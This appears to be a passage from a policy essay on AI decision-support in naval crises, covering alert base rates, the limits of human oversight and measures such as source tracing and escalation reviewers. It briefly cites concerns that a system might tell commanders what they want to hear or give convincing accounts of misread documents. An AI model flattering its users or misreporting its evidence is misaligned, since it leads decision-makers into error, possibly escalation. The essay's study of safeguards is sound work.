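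A person can greatly improve these odds. Suppose an officer checks the original evidence for every flagged ship, and rejects nine in ten of the false alarms but also one in ten of the correct alerts. The 20 false alarms fall to two, and the chance that a remaining ship is carrying the parts rises from 4.5% to 30%. If the officer reads only the system's summary, which looks equally convincing for every ship, the chance stays at 4.5%. Asking a second AI system to read the same misleading intercept might not help much either.

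Now suppose a photograph shows the parts on the deck of a southern ship, so the admiral is certain about the cargo. She still doesn't know how the southern government will respond if her sailors board the ship. It might protest, send frigates to escort the next one, or open fire.

To combine the two questions, suppose that stopping the parts has a value of 10 and that the harm from a shooting incident is 200 on the same scale. Let p be the chance that the ship is carrying the parts, and q the amount by which boarding it would raise the chance of shooting. Boarding is worthwhile only if 10p is greater than 200q, so q must be less than p/20.

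| Chance that the ship is carrying the parts | Boarding is worthwhile if it raises the chance of shooting by less than |
| --- | --- |
| 4.5% (the alert alone) | 0.2 percentage points |
| 30% (after checking the evidence) | 1.5 points |
| 100% (after the photograph) | 5 points |

If one adviser thinks boarding would raise the chance of shooting by 2 percentage points and another thinks 20, both would advise against boarding at first and again after the officer's check. They would disagree about whether to board only once the photograph arrived. The better evidence about the cargo makes the decision depend entirely on the southern reaction, and the admiral cannot tell from the photograph which adviser is right about that.

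### How much can the human contribute?

Many people see human judgement as a safeguard that no machine can replace. Human Rights Watch (2023) considers it essential for complying with the laws of war, and Senator Kirsten Gillibrand told NOTUS that lethal decisions "require a conscience, not just an algorithm". A commander can refuse an unlawful order, and a court can hold her responsible for obeying one. She may also think of something that isn't in the data, as Petrov did when he asked himself why anyone would start a nuclear war with five missiles.

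A human overseer can be useful even if she is no more accurate than the machine. If she can stop an attack but not start one, she adds some protection whenever she catches a mistake that the machine missed. This is a good argument for requiring her approval before a boarding or a strike. The argument is weaker if holding back is also dangerous, as the deterrence model predicts when a rival is testing for weakness, because a mistaken veto could then also lead to war.

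Other researchers doubt that a person can adequately oversee these systems under the conditions in which armed forces use them. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point to recommendations that officers can't check under time pressure, and to officers who lose the skill of making assessments because the software always makes them. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) warns that AI-powered weapons may cause unanticipated escalation, work poorly in unfamiliar environments and erode human oversight. These problems could easily occur together in a crisis. The system most needs correction in situations unlike its training data, but these are often also new to the officer, which makes her least able to provide it.

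Making someone responsible doesn't solve this. A lieutenant who has to approve 40 targets an hour has 90 seconds for each. His superiors can blame him for a mistake, but he may have had no real chance to prevent it.

However, much of the evidence for human weakness comes from people who answered quickly and alone. The Canadian intelligence analysts, who had time, colleagues and a manager's review, forecast very well, though mostly on questions they had chosen. So some of the weakness probably comes from working conditions, which armed forces can change.

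AI could also improve human judgement. When a system flags a ship, it could also report how often past boardings led to shooting, suggest ways to avoid boarding, and list evidence that would show the alert was wrong. It could do this in minutes, while a staff might need days. AI systems now do about as well as the best human forecasters in general tournaments, so their base rates and estimates may well be better than an ordinary duty officer's.

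AI could also give people more time to think. If software cuts the preparation of a strike from a day to an hour, the commander can use the other 23 hours to consider whether the strike is wise, or she can order 24 times as many strikes. In the 2026 war with Iran, the pace of more than 1,000 targets in the first day suggests that American commanders mostly used the time saved to order more strikes. A navy that wants its commanders to use that time for deliberation has to build this into the process, for example by making the system present alternatives before it recommends anything.

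Tournaments measure how well AI forecasts by itself, not whether its advice makes officers better at judging escalation. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that a system might give commanders the answers they want, or recommend escalation because it gives too little weight to politics. If the same system produces both the alert and the reassuring base rate, one mistake about the situation could distort both. It would be safer to get the second opinion from a different system that isn't given the first one's answer.

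The sceptics seem right that nobody should rely on a single officer's estimate of how a rival will react. But an officer who has time and can see the original evidence can be a very good check on facts, as the example of the ships shows. Whether requiring human approval makes a crisis safer therefore depends on what else the rules give the approver, such as time and access to the original evidence.

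### Measures that might help

Eight measures could help, though researchers have tested some much better than others. None of the tests measured decisions in a real crisis.

| Measure | Evidence | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calibration training | Trials with officials and volunteer forecasters, on factual statements and forecasts | From a few minutes to a few hours per person |
| Recording an estimate before seeing the AI's output | Everyone did this in the aircraft and drone experiments, so there was no comparison group | A few minutes per decision, and access to the raw evidence |
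| Structured analogies | Eight past conflicts, only one of them military | Several experts' time |
| Acting out the rival's response | The same eight conflicts, with students | About six people per forecast |
| Tracing claims to their sources | Real cases, including the Chinese ship | Perhaps half an hour per alert |
| A separate reviewer for escalation | Indirect, from experiments on bias in groups | An extra officer on every shift, and some delay |
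| Minimum decision times | Indirect, from laboratory games and the Cuban missile crisis | Missed opportunities, and no use under attack |
| Contact with the other side | Real cases and experts' estimates | Warning the rival, who may also lie |

Source tracing is probably the best use of a reviewer's time on questions of fact. An officer or analyst follows each important claim back to the original intercept or photograph. If that takes half an hour per ship, checking the 21 that the system flagged would take about ten and a half hours. The records that the Senate draft would require should make tracing easier. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want armed forces to keep the written reasoning that AI models produce, though their memo reports no test of this. Such reasoning may show an officer where to look, but the officer still has to read the original document because a model can give a well-argued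 explanation of a document it has misread.

Asking people for their own estimate first didn't stop them from deferring to the machine in the drone experiments. A more certain benefit of asking is that the navy can record how the advice changes an officer's answers. Suppose an officer judges 200 alerts, and gets 140 right on his own and 150 right after seeing the system's advice. If he changed 30 answers, 20 for the better and 10 for the worse, the navy learns that the advice helps him overall but that a third of his changes are mistakes. It could keep the same kind of record for short-term forecasts about a rival, such as whether the south will send another ship within two days. Getting the officer's own estimate takes more effort than it seems, because he needs to see the raw evidence, and navies buy these systems partly because there is too much of it for anyone to read.

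Calibration training is cheap and well suited to the AI curriculum that the White House memorandum ordered for national security staff. Officers could learn about the limits of their own judgement in the same course that teaches them what AI can and can't do. But a navy should score its officers' forecasts before training them, because overconfident officials and underconfident analysts need opposite corrections.

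The admiral's staff could prepare structured analogies for the southern reaction before any crisis begins. They would collect past cases in which one country's forces stopped or boarded another's ship, and record for each whether the ship's government had agreed, whether the cargo was there and what happened next. Doing this in peacetime would prevent anyone from choosing cases to fit an alert that had already arrived. In Green and Armstrong's study, the method was still wrong more than half the time and its advantage came mostly from non-military conflicts, which is a reason to use it to widen the discussion rather than to settle it.

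Acting out the rival's response did better in the same conflicts, but it needs many players. Ten six-player games would need 60 people. If the southern team opened fire in seven of the ten, the 95% confidence interval for how often such teams would do so would run from about 35% to 93%. Games are even less useful for measuring a small risk. If southern teams opened fire in 2% of games, the navy would need 149 games, with almost 900 players, to have a 95% chance of seeing it once. A few games could still reveal a response that nobody had thought of, which may be more useful to the admiral than a percentage. Language models could play thousands of games cheaply, but the models in Lamparth and colleagues' wargame hardly changed their decisions when the researchers changed the players' characters. A thousand such games might therefore include only a few different ones.

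Armed forces already have legal advisers who review whether a strike is lawful. In Rosen and Anderson-Samways' example of a decision-support system, an officer, a commander and a military lawyer weigh the chance that a target will escape against the danger to civilians. Nobody in the example is responsible for judging what the enemy will do afterwards. A separate reviewer could take on that job. For a proposed boarding, for example, the reviewer could write down the chance of shooting if it goes ahead and if it does not, before hearing what the commander wants.

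The reviewer should probably come from another headquarters, because groups tend to share their members' hawkish biases. She also needs some power, which the officers on USS Sides lacked when they judged the airliner correctly. One option is to let her delay a boarding for a few hours but not forbid it. If she objected to everything, commanders would soon stop listening. It would also be hard to show that she was wrong, because nobody learns what would have happened if the action had gone ahead.

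A minimum decision time makes sense for some actions but would be deadly for others. A merchant ship travelling at 15 knots covers 90 nautical miles in six hours, so a navy that waits that long can usually still catch it, and a school building doesn't move. But the captain of a ship under missile attack can't wait. The Department of Defense directive makes a similar distinction by exempting some operator-supervised defences against sudden attacks from its senior review. A rule setting a minimum decision time could exempt the same defences.

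Waiting helps only if people use the time. Five minutes of discussion did not make teams in the button game more peaceful, but Kennedy's delay after the loss of the U-2 left another day for diplomacy. Six hours would be enough to trace an alert to its sources and get an answer from the reviewer, but a rival that knew about the rule could also use those hours to move the ship into its own waters.

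Unlike the other measures, contact with the other side lets the admiral learn something from the people who will decide how to respond. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), Sullivan, the US national security adviser, reported that Biden had stressed communication between the two armed forces as the most effective way to avert mistakes and miscalculation. Experts on nuclear risk also rated a secure network between leaders highly, but they were giving an opinion about a network that doesn't exist yet.

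The north could ask for the ship to be inspected in a neutral port, as happened with the Yinhe in 1993. If the south agrees, the north can check the cargo without boarding the ship at sea. If the south refuses, the north would learn a little about the cargo and the southern government's mood, although a government with nothing to hide might also refuse on principle. Asking would reveal that the north was watching the ship, and perhaps how. It might also lead the crew to throw the parts overboard, which would remove the need to board.

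Such a request works best if both governments agree beforehand on who may make it and who will answer. CNAS (2026) recommends working-level talks between American and Chinese experts on the use of AI in nuclear operations. Similar talks between navies could cover what each side will do when a machine flags one of the other side's ships.
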